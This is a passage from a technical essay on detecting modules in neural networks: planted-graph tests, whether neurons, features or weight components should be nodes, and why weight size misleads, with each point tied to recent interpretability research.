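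With heavier tails, a few edges can dominate. The theorem also requires the modules' eigenvalue to exceed the largest single weight. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the strongest of 12,000 edges is typically about 26 times the mean, but the modules' eigenvalue is at most 11.6 times the mean. The theorem then gives no guarantee even at step 0, when the modules are clearest. This control is therefore a good test of whether a method works when a few weights are very strong.

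**Shuffled weights.** A method may find modules from where the edges are or from how strong they are. To test which it uses, the researcher makes one set of graphs in which only the placement of edges depends on the modules, and another in which only the weights do. Shuffling the weights among existing edges should leave the modules in the first set intact and destroy those in the second. If a method still finds modules in the second set after the shuffle, they are false.

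**Unequal sizes.** In this version, one module has 150 units in each layer and the other has 350. The generator keeps the same $\lambda$ at each step and the same average number of edges per unit. The n-cut of the planted modules is still $1-\lambda$, and the tree argument gives the same threshold as for equal modules. Any difference in recovery would therefore suggest that the method is biased toward groups of equal size. The share of edges inside a module is a poor guide to the threshold, because at the threshold units in the small module have only about half of their edges inside it, while units in the large one have 78%.

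**Signed weights.** The last control places edges evenly, with $s = 0.5$, but marks the modules perfectly by making every weight inside a module $+1$ and every weight between modules $-1$. Because the method takes absolute values, the graph it clusters has no modules, and it can do no better than chance. A method that kept the signs would find the modules easily, since their eigenvalue would be 12.9 against a limit of 3.6. *Regularized spectral methods for clustering signed networks* (2020) analyses such methods, including a version for sparse graphs that adds a small constant to the positive and negative parts separately. Failure on this control would come from how the researcher built the graph, because any clustering algorithm would fail without the signs.

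### What to measure

The false-alarm rate is the share of module-free graphs whose n-cut is lower than that of all 50 of their shuffled copies. The basic version should produce about ten false alarms in 500 graphs, and would produce 17 or more by chance only about 2% of the time. Testing every step of a history requires more care, because neighbouring snapshots are almost identical and one accidental pattern can cause a long run of false alarms.

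The recovery curve shows the ARI within layers at each step, averaged over about 100 independent histories. Even the best possible method's score would fall as the threshold approached, because more units would by chance have most of their edges in the wrong module. The gap between the method's curve and the reference method's curve is therefore more informative than the gap between the method's curve and a perfect score.

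The third measure is the delay in reporting the merger, which also has to be determined from the shuffle test. One workable rule dates the merger to the first of five successive steps at which at least one shuffled copy has an n-cut as low as the original graph's. The delay is that step minus 69. A delay of −25, as the calculation for $k = 2$ suggests, would mean that the method stopped reporting the modules much too early. If the delay is positive, the ARI of the groups should be checked. An ARI still clearly above 0 means that the finite graph contains some evidence of the modules past the estimated threshold, while an ARI near 0 means that the method is reporting modules it hasn't found.

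Running the history backwards turns the merger into a split. A method that treats each snapshot separately gives the same results in both directions. For a method that starts from its previous answer, the difference between the two directions measures how strongly that answer biases the new one.

### How to read the outcomes

At step 0, 95% of the edges lie inside two large, equal modules. There is little reason to expect a method that can't find these to find fainter ones in a trained network with a similar graph. Success is weaker evidence than failure because, according to *Quality, Stability, and Selection* (2026), a result on a planted benchmark transfers to a real network "only insofar as that network resembles" the generator's graphs. The table assumes the researcher has already ruled out bugs.

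| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The method misses the modules at step 0, but the reference method finds them | The method is unsuitable for layered graphs of this kind, and its results on similar trained networks deserve little trust |
| It loses the modules near step 44 with $k = 2$, but not with $k = 4$ | The layers have displaced the modules, so a negative result with two groups is not evidence that a network lacks modules |
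| It loses them well before the reference method at every $k$ | The graph contains evidence that the method fails to use |
| Both methods lose them near step 69 | The graph no longer contains enough evidence, and neither method is at fault |
| Both lose them much earlier | The threshold estimate is probably too optimistic for a graph of this size |
| False alarms are rare in the basic version but common with uneven units | Significant results on trained networks may come from a few strongly connected units |
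| Recovery is good with equal weights but poor with heavy-tailed ones | A few strong weights can hide modules from the method |
| Recovery is worse with unequal modules | The method favours groups of similar size |
| The method fails only on signed weights | Taking absolute values has removed the evidence, so the researcher should change the graph before changing the algorithm |
| The method passes every version that its input allows | It recovers densely connected groups that span the layers of a sparse graph; whether such groups exist in a trained network, or do anything there, remains open |

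## What should count as a node: neurons, features or weight components

In the worked test, the generator supplied 2,000 units and the method only had to group them. A researcher studying a trained network first has to choose what counts as a node. A neuron may take part in several unrelated functions, and a function may exist only as a pattern across many neurons, so the obvious choice of one node per neuron may not work well.

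### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is the storing of more features than there are neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, each either present or absent:

| Feature present | Activation of neuron 1, $x_1$ | Activation of neuron 2, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can recover all three features with three units. The first computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, which is 1 for A and 0 for the others. The second computes $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ for B, and the third computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ for C.

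This works as long as only one feature is present. If A and B occur together, their activations add up to (1, 1), which the next layer reads as C. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, a share $p$ of all (1, 1) patterns come from A and B instead of C. This error rate is tolerable at $p = 1\%$, but at 50% the pattern can't distinguish A and B together from C. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely present. Large layers can also superpose more features. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a layer can hold far more than 768 features with little interference between any two.

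Suppose that A and C serve one sub-task and B serves another. The two neurons can only be grouped together or separated. If they are together, one group contains all three features. If they are separated, neuron 2 still takes part in both sub-tasks. A researcher who removes neuron 2 to switch off B also changes C from (1, 1) to (1, 0), so the next layer receives the activations for A. A better clustering algorithm wouldn't help, because no partition of the neurons matches the partition of the features. The ARI can't compare the two partitions, because one divides neurons and the other divides features.

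Sharing a neuron does no harm, however, if the features on it all belong to the same module. Suppose there are four equal modules and each neuron carries three features. If the features are assigned at random, only about 6% of neurons have all three from the same module. If training puts related features on the same neuron, most neurons may still have a clear module. Whether a neuron's features are related therefore matters more for a module search than how many it carries.

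### Letting modules overlap

One response is to let a node belong to several modules. Edoardo Airoldi and colleagues introduced the mixed-membership block model in 2008. Each node $i$ has a list of shares $\pi_i$ that add up to 1, one for each module. For every pair of nodes, the generator draws a module for each node according to its shares, then draws an edge with the probability $P$ for those two modules. Overall, the probability of an edge is

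$$\sum_{r,s} \pi_{ir}\,P_{rs}\,\pi_{js}.$$

In the eight-node example, nodes connect with probability 0.8 inside a module and 0.1 between modules. A node that belongs half to each module therefore connects to any other node with probability 0.45. Two such nodes share both modules, yet they are less likely to connect than two nodes that belong entirely to the same module, which connect with probability 0.8. In Jaewon Yang and Jure Leskovec's 2012 model, each shared module gives a pair of nodes a separate chance of an edge, so two shared modules with probability 0.8 each give an edge with probability $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. The first model suits neurons that divide a limited number of connections between two functions, and the second suits neurons that have a full set of connections for each function.

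Overlapping modules also need a different score, because the ARI only applies when each node belongs to exactly one module. The omega index extends the ARI to overlapping modules by comparing how many modules each pair of nodes shares in the planted grouping and in the one the method found.

Letting modules overlap solves only part of the problem. In the three-feature example, a method could correctly report that neuron 2 serves both B and C. But which of the two it serves at a given moment depends on neuron 1, and a list of each module's members doesn't show this. Researchers who want one node per function therefore need nodes other than neurons.

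### Features as nodes

A sparse autoencoder works like the crosscoder that Bayazit and colleagues used, but on a single checkpoint. Its training penalty keeps most features at zero for any given input. In the example, the penalty is lower for describing (1, 1) as C alone than as A plus B, so each feature could get its own node.

The 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, argued for this approach on the grounds that a model's internal space grows too fast with size for anyone to search it unless it splits into independent parts. The researchers learned one dictionary of 512 features and another of 4,096. The number of nodes therefore depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, whereas a planted graph has a definite number. A larger dictionary may also replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, a problem known as feature splitting.

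The features may also have little to do with what the network learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. A module search therefore needs a null model for the nodes as well as for the groups, because shuffling the edges between features doesn't test whether the features reflect anything the network learned.

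*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions the assumption that a feature is a direction. Hewitt trained a single vector to add to a language model's activations, and it steered the model towards four different tasks depending only on its strength. He also found two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. Many features may still behave like directions, and Hewitt accepts that methods based on this assumption often work. But a node defined by its direction could have different functions at different strengths.

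### Parts of the weights as nodes

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights instead of the activations. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each term is a matrix of rank one, which means that it responds to one input pattern, $V_c$, and writes one output pattern, $U_c$. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can handle features in superposition. Two subcomponents can also share a single weight:

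$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part adds the two inputs and writes the result to the first output. The second copies the first input to both outputs. Each part contributes half of the weight of 2. In a graph of neurons this weight is a single edge, so even a method that groups edges instead of nodes couldn't divide it correctly.

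Infinitely many sums give the same matrix, so the method looks for one in which only a few subcomponents matter for any given token. For each token, a second network predicts the importance $g$ of every subcomponent, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between $g$ and 1, so a subcomponent with $g = 1$ stays unchanged, while one with $g = 0$ can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. Training penalizes any resulting change in the model's output, both when these numbers are random and when a search has chosen them to change the output as much as possible.

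Removing any combination of unimportant subcomponents must therefore leave the output unchanged. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both have to count as important. Without this requirement, the method could also create a separate subcomponent for every training example, which would reproduce the output perfectly but show nothing about how the network computes it.

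The team applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices, and the method used 9,972 of them, of which about 205 mattered for a typical token. In further runs, they varied the number allowed from half to four times the original, and the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to treat subcomponents as nodes, because their number depends more on the network than on the researcher's choices.

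Many subcomponents have recognizable roles. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". In the attention layers, most subcomponents span several heads. For example, attention to the previous token depends on a pair of subcomponents with weights in several heads, and removing one of the pair greatly reduces attention to recent tokens. A graph with heads as nodes would split this function across several nodes.

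The decomposition is still far from complete. Keeping only the subcomponents with any predicted importance raises the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search can also find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal drastically changes the output.

### From subcomponents to larger components

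Each subcomponent lies in one matrix, but a mechanism may need several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a clustering step, which groups subcomponents that matter for the same tokens. A group counts as important for a token if any of its members is. The step looks for groups with a low total cost:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i).$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of token positions at which group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the length needed to name the group each time it is important, and the second is the length needed to describe its contents. Merging two subcomponents removes one name wherever both are important, but adds unneeded description wherever only one is.

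The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs until one group is left. At each step it usually picks one of the merges that leave the objective lowest, with some randomness so that it doesn't get stuck. The researchers then go back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the objective.

The setting $\alpha$ controls how large the groups become. By the paper's approximate rule, two equally common subcomponents among 10,000 groups merge at $\alpha = 10$ if each matters in at least 60% of the cases where the other does. The threshold rises to 88% at $\alpha = 50$. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully. They rarely used the groups, because single subcomponents were usually clear enough.

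The clustering step also compares the importance of subcomponents only at the same position in the text. The two-head circuit that continues A B C A B with C works by passing information between positions, so the clustering could miss that its parts belong together. A researcher could test this step by planting in a graph groups of subcomponents that matter together, some at the same position and some at different ones, and counting how many groups the algorithm recovers.

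### The dispute over neurons

Extracting features or weight components is unnecessary if neurons are already good nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues gave some support for this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons from its MLP layers as with sparse-autoencoder features.

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, as Bushnaq does, goes further. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image network with almost no easily interpreted neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.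 In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

He also followed neurons during training and often saw their functions branch out. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. These figures are preliminary, and he notes that they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

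*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one clearly dominant function. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons, however, did have unrelated functions.

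Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't measure how many neurons belong to a single module, because a neuron can contribute one concept at a time and still be active in unrelated settings. For example, one neuron in their study promotes the name "John" both in text about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A method that groups neurons by topic would have to assign it to either computer security or the Bible, a problem that grouping by output avoids. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons,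 so a neuron that is easy to interpret can still be a small part of a function.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### What the critics dispute

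The news site Newsroom America (2026) reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also responding to the essay, said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, because describing every neuron wouldn't explain how they work together.

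A more specific reply concerns sparsity. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

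| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This shows that the part of the graph in use gets larger as models grow, so even when we know what each node does, more is left for the module search to explain. It doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity also came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. It is unknown whether this applies to the model Tigges and colleagues used.

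testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results come from. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a fair request, since a neuron may appear to have one job only because the sample never included its other one.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the older view that each neuron contributes to several features depending on context. They add that even perfect features would have some misleading weights between them.

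Linda Linsefors, a co-author of the paper on weight components, takes a position in between. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), she expects superposition in the residual stream, the shared set of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that the decomposition found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than there are MLP neurons. The published figures support this, with 12,288 MLP neurons in the model and only 9,972 subcomponents in use, even including those in the attention layers. But the decomposition loses a good deal of the model's performance, so it may have missed many rare subcomponents.

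### What each answer means for planted graphs

If neurons are sound nodes, planted graphs become a better model of a trained network, because the number of nodes is known, the nodes are the same at every checkpoint, and finding them doesn't require training a second network. The attention layers would still need a different kind of node. Cammarata's figures also suggest a change to the generator. A neuron whose positive and negative activations have different functions counts as two clean poles, but as a single node it belongs to two modules, so each pole should be a separate node.

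If neurons mix unrelated features, a test on neuron-like nodes checks the wrong object. A method could recover every planted module and still fail on a trained network, because no partition of its neurons would match the functions. A researcher could measure how much mixing a method tolerates by planting modules among features and then hiding the features. Let $F$ be the table of edge weights between features, and let $M$ have a row for each neuron and a column for each feature, with entries that give how strongly the neuron carries the feature. The method receives only the neuron graph

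$$M F M^\top.$$

Suppose the only edge in the three-feature example joins A and C and has weight 1. The neuron graph has an edge of weight 1 between the two neurons. A method would reasonably group the two neurons, so B would seem to belong with A and C even though it has no edge to either.

The researcher could vary how often features from different modules share a neuron. If methods fail to recover the modules only when such sharing is common, the evidence that neurons mostly combine related concepts would support searching for modules in neuron graphs.

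If weight components are the right nodes, a planted graph can test how well a method groups them, but not whether the decomposition found the right components. The generator would also need to add nodes during training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each training update as changes to existing subcomponents plus new ones. Researchers could then record when nodes appear in a real network and use that record to set the rate at which the generator adds them.

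## Why connection strength is a poor guide to function

A block model has no structure beyond its edges, but a neural network's edges serve a computation. The size of a weight doesn't determine how much it contributes to that computation.

### One function, many weight graphs

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. Multiplying the sum by 10 therefore multiplies the output by 10. This means that multiplying all the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 become 20 and 0.3, and $2 \times 3 = 20 \times 0.3$. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines this rescaling for the general case, in which the unit's bias (a constant added to its sum) is multiplied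 by the same factor as the incoming weights.

The weight graph does change, and its modules can change with it. The table shows four networks, each a chain of five units with no biases: an input A, three hidden ReLUs B, C and D, and an output E. All four multiply a positive input by 150, but the division into two groups with the lowest n-cut is not the same for all of them.

| Version | Weights A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | Best division | n-cut |
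|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 2, 3, 5 | AB and CDE | 0.28 |
| C rescaled by 10 | 5, 20, 0.3, 5 | ABC and DE | 0.035 |
| Every hidden unit's incoming weight set to $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 53 | ABC and DE | 0.21 |
| Incoming and outgoing weights made equal | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | Tie between the two | 0.53 |

Rescaling C moves it to the other group and makes the network look eight times as modular. A large enough factor would bring the n-cut arbitrarily close to zero. Comparing the network with shuffled versions of its weights doesn't correct for this effect, because shuffling spreads out the strong weights of highly scaled units.

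Training does, however, make some scales more likely than others. L2 regularization penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 for weights of 2 and 3 but about 400 for weights of 20 and 0.3, so it pushes each unit towards a balance between its incoming and outgoing weights. This makes the weight graph of a trained network less arbitrary than the table suggests, but part of its pattern still comes from how the network was trained rather than what it computes.

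Other changes also leave the function alone. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several:

- A new unit can have any incoming weights at all if its outgoing weights are zero.
- Two copies can replace one unit if each has half of its outgoing weights.
- Weights from the input can change freely in ways that never matter for the data. If a corner pixel is blank in every image, for instance, its weights can take any value.

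In the first and third cases, strong edges can tie together units that have no functional connection.

### What published methods do about scale

Filan and colleagues noticed the rescaling problem when they trained small networks to recognize digits, using a penalty that favors clusterable weights. A network could have lowered the penalty just by rescaling its units, which would not make it "any more modular in any real sense". They therefore rescaled each hidden unit after every training step so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias added up to 2. The penalty still lowered the average n-cut after pruning from 7.11 to 5.51, while accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

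They describe this step only for networks trained with the penalty, not for the ordinary networks they compared with shuffled copies. In convolutional networks with batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's values during training, they included the scale factors in the edge weights. This makes the graph match the weights that the network effectively uses, but when a ReLU follows the normalization, its input can still be scaled up and its outgoing weights shrunk to compensate. Their graphs also leave out biases, so a unit's edges count as much as any others even if a large negative bias keeps the unit from ever becoming active.

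Golechha and colleagues trained networks to have a high share of squared weight inside groups, and the main text of their paper doesn't describe any step to stop rescaling from changing that share. Suppose one ReLU unit has outgoing weights of 2 inside its group and 1 outside, and another has 1 inside and 2 outside. The share of squared outgoing weight inside groups is 50%. If the first unit's outgoing weights grow tenfold and its incoming weights shrink tenfold, the share rises to 79%, but the network still computes the same function. Training could have raised their score partly through this kind of rescaling, although nobody has measured how much.

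*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which presents a measure of a network's complexity, calls such freedoms "superfluous" and argues that they should ideally not affect researchers' tools. Fixing the scale by a rule meets this requirement, since equivalent versions of a unit then give the same graph. But the last two rows of the table use different rules and give different results for C, so the researcher's choice of rule can still determine the modules. The correlation graphs of Hod and colleagues avoid this problem because multiplying a unit's activations by a positive number doesn't change their correlations.

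### Large weights between parts that never interact

Transformers pose a further problem because their parts communicate through the shared residual stream. A researcher can calculate a direct weight, called a virtual weight, for each pair of parts by multiplying the weights that write to the stream by the weights that read from it.

In August 2026, Turner and colleagues at Anthropic did this for a single-layer transformer. Their nodes were the input tokens, the positions in the text, 4,096 features from a transcoder, and the possible next tokens. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights.

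The stream in this model has only 256 numbers, so the virtual weights can't vary independently. For example, the 16.8 million direct weights from input tokens to next tokens depend on only about 2.1 million parameters. When training strengthens a useful weight, it changes many others as a side effect. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weight" for a weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

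For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

To find such weights, the researchers used two scores. A weight's effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a weight $w$ from a source with activity $s$ to a possible next token with probability $p$, it is

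$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p(1-p)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over about 537 million tokens of text. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error when the researchers remove it. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, because removing it improves the predictions.

The formula shows why size is a poor guide. Suppose two weights leave the same source, and one is four times as large as the other. If the larger weight's target has a probability of 0.01% and the smaller weight's target has a probability of 30%, the larger weight is about 130 times less effective. A weight has an effect only when its source is active and its target is plausible, so training puts little pressure on a large weight if the two never happen together. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective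 weights from "IN". The weight to "E" rises to second place when the weights are ranked by effectiveness.

The table shows how many of the virtual weights mattered. The figures on helpfulness come from a random sample of 7,765 weights.

| Group of weights | Share |
|---|---|
| Least effective weights, whose removal raises the prediction error by about 0.01 (from 3.38) | 70% |
| Least effective weights, whose removal raises it by about 0.07 | 85% |
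| Helpful on average | 47.6% |
| No effect | 12.7% |
| Enough to keep 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.4% |
| Enough to keep 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% |

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Large weights were sometimes the right ones, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights promote parts of Chinese characters. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words had its largest weights on tokens in Arabic script. Another feature, which responds to new lines in computer code, gets its strongest positive direct weights from positions in the text. Position also reaches this feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value, so together they have little effect on when the feature becomes active.

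Turner and colleagues' results suggest that interference could mislead a search for modules on the raw virtual weights, though they didn't look for modules themselves. The interference probably isn't spread evenly, because it comes from overlapping directions in the residual stream. Features with similar directions would share many of the same misleading edges, and a method could group them into a module for that reason alone. If the interference were spread evenly, it would act like the random edges between groups in a block model, which a good method can tolerate.

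This argument applies to graphs of virtual weights. In the simple layered networks that Filan and colleagues studied, each weight between neighbouring units is a separate parameter, so training can change one without changing the rest.

### Separate structure without separate functions

Even when the structural modules are beyond doubt, they may not have separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two halves of 100 neurons. Every neuron connected to all the others in its own half, and the researchers set the fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the halves. The modularity of this division is

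$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

where $1/(1+p)$ is the share of connections inside the halves. $Q$ ranges from 0, when every possible connection exists, to almost 0.5, when only one connection runs in each direction.

Each half received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The task is well suited to being split between the halves, because each half can recognize its own digit and needs only one bit of information from the other half (whether the other digit is odd or even).

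The researchers measured specialization in three ways:

- **Bottleneck.** They passed each half's output through five neurons, froze the network, and retrained only the last connections to name one of the digits. A specialized half should do well on its own digit and badly on the other.
- **Weight mask.** They searched for the 5% of weights that were best at recognizing one digit, and counted how many lay in each half.
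- **Correlation.** They kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a half's activity remained.

Specialization increased with modularity on all three measures, but mostly near the maximum:

| $Q$ | Connections in each direction | Specialization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | About 1,760 of 10,000 | Little or none |
| 0.40 | About 1,110 | Starts to rise substantially on the weight-mask measure |
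| 0.49 | About 100 | Starts to rise on the other two measures |

The later version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), reaches the same general conclusion. It uses halves of 25 neurons and tests them by switching off one half instead of using the weight mask. Specialization is still weak at $Q$ above 0.4 and rises sharply only near the maximum $Q$. The threshold of 0.49 is therefore specific to the earlier networks and measures.

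The later experiments also help explain the result. When each half saw only its own digit, the main influence on specialization was the number of connections between the halves. $Q$ doesn't capture this number, because it compares the density of connections between the halves with the density inside them. At $Q = 0.49$, halves of 100 neurons have about 100 connections in each direction, but halves of 25 neurons have only about six. A larger network can therefore have the same $Q$ but many more connections for sharing information between its halves.

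The halves also specialized less when both saw both digits, and then mainly if each was too small to recognize two digits. Specialization largely disappeared when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one then revealed much about the other. Specialization also changed while the network was running. When many connections joined the halves, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate, and a single partition can't represent this change.

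These results may not generalize far. The halves needed to share only one bit, which Béna and Goodman suggest may be why specialization required so few connections. Their $Q$ counts connections but ignores their strength, so some networks may have had many connections that carried little information. In some networks, one half made all the decisions and the other supplied context, a division of labour that the measures didn't count.

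In the networks of Tomoda and colleagues, by contrast, a penalty on shared information separated the activity of the two halves even though structural modularity reached only about 0.1. High modularity is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for separate functions. This weakens the case for inferring functions from the groups that Filan and colleagues found. In their pruned digit networks, about 26% of the edge weight stayed inside the 12 groups. If the groups had similar total weights, $Q$ was about 0.18 out of a possible 0.92, a much smaller fraction of the maximum than 0.35 out of 0.5.

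### Building edges from effects

One could reply that these arguments count against graphs of weights but not against looking for modules. An edge can instead measure how much one unit affects the output through another, for example by multiplying the first unit's activation by the weight between them and by the output's sensitivity to the second unit.

In the chain of five units, with an input of 1, the edge from B to C has an attribution of $5 \times 2 \times 15 = 150$. After C is rescaled, the weight is ten times larger but the output is ten times less sensitive to C, so the attribution is still $5 \times 20 \times 1.5 = 150$. Every edge in the chain has an attribution of 150 in all four versions of the network. C therefore belongs equally to both sides, which makes sense because nothing in the function ties it to one of them.

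*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a similar result for single units. It scores each unit by the variance of its activation times the sum of its squared outgoing weights, and rescaling does not change this score. Ranking units by variance alone can give almost any order, depending on their scales.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses the idea to search for modules. The method replaces the neurons in each layer with new directions, chosen to interact as little as possible. It then calculates attributions between directions in neighbouring layers on every example, combines them over the dataset, and looks for modules in the resulting graph. A companion paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), designs such a graph to stay the same under a wider range of changes, including any reversible linear mixing of a layer's activations. It proves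 that the directions fully separate when the step between layers is linear, but leaves open whether they do in general.

Weighting edges by their effects fixes much of this problem. Units that never become active or have no outgoing connections get no weight, and interference weights mostly become faint. A graph of effects would also show whether the many connections between the two halves of Béna and Goodman's network carried much information, which their count of connections can't show.

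Using more than the size of the weights doesn't guarantee clear modules. Golechha and colleagues also grouped units by how similarly training adjusted their weights, on the idea that weights that change together belong to the same circuit. This measures shared training history, not causal effect. The groups were slightly more separate than those based on weights, but still not far above chance.

### What effects leave undecided

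An effect always depends on the inputs. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is interference on the text that Turner and colleagues used, but it would be useful on text where "utions" did follow "IN". Two researchers may find different modules in the same network if one measures effects on computer code and the other on novels. A weight graph doesn't have this problem, since it requires no data.

An edge's strength also depends on how its effects are averaged over inputs. Suppose one edge has an effect of 10 on one input in 10,000 and none on the others, while another has an effect of 0.1 on every input. The ordinary average makes the second edge 100 times as strong. The quadratic mean, which *The Local Interaction Basis* uses, squares the effects before averaging and makes the two edges equal. A module that serves a rare behaviour could therefore be clear in a graph built with the quadratic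 mean but almost invisible in one built with the ordinary average.

Attributions can also miss real effects. Suppose a ReLU receives +2 from one unit and −5 from another, so its output is 0. A small change in either input has no effect, so an attribution based on sensitivity gives both edges a value of zero. But removing the second edge raises the output to 2. Turner and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen to a feature without a given weight instead of relying on the gradient. Removing one edge at a time can also miss effects, because another part of the network may do the same job, as with the six neurons for the word "an" that Shilov and colleagues found.

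Calculating helpfulness for every weight also required too much computation, even in the one-layer model, so the researchers had to use samples. Effectiveness takes less computation, but it didn't separate helpful from harmful weights among the moderately effective ones. After the researchers removed the least effective weights, tens of millions still remained.

Finally, effects can be harder to cluster than weights. The sizes of the direct weights from "IN" roughly followed a bell curve, but their effectiveness varied by ten orders of magnitude. In the worked test, much milder variation removed the theoretical guarantee of recovery. To check how serious the problem is, a researcher could give planted edges the same spread of strengths as measured effects, then test whether the method still finds the modules and whether taking logarithms first would help.

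## Whether a network has one correct division into modules

Several divisions into modules can describe the same neural network well, even after a researcher has settled what counts as a node and an edge. Validating methods on planted graphs can obscure this. A planted graph has a known correct division, the partition its generator started from, so using such graphs as tests suggests that a trained network has a correct division too, even if nobody knows it.

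### Labels are not an answer key

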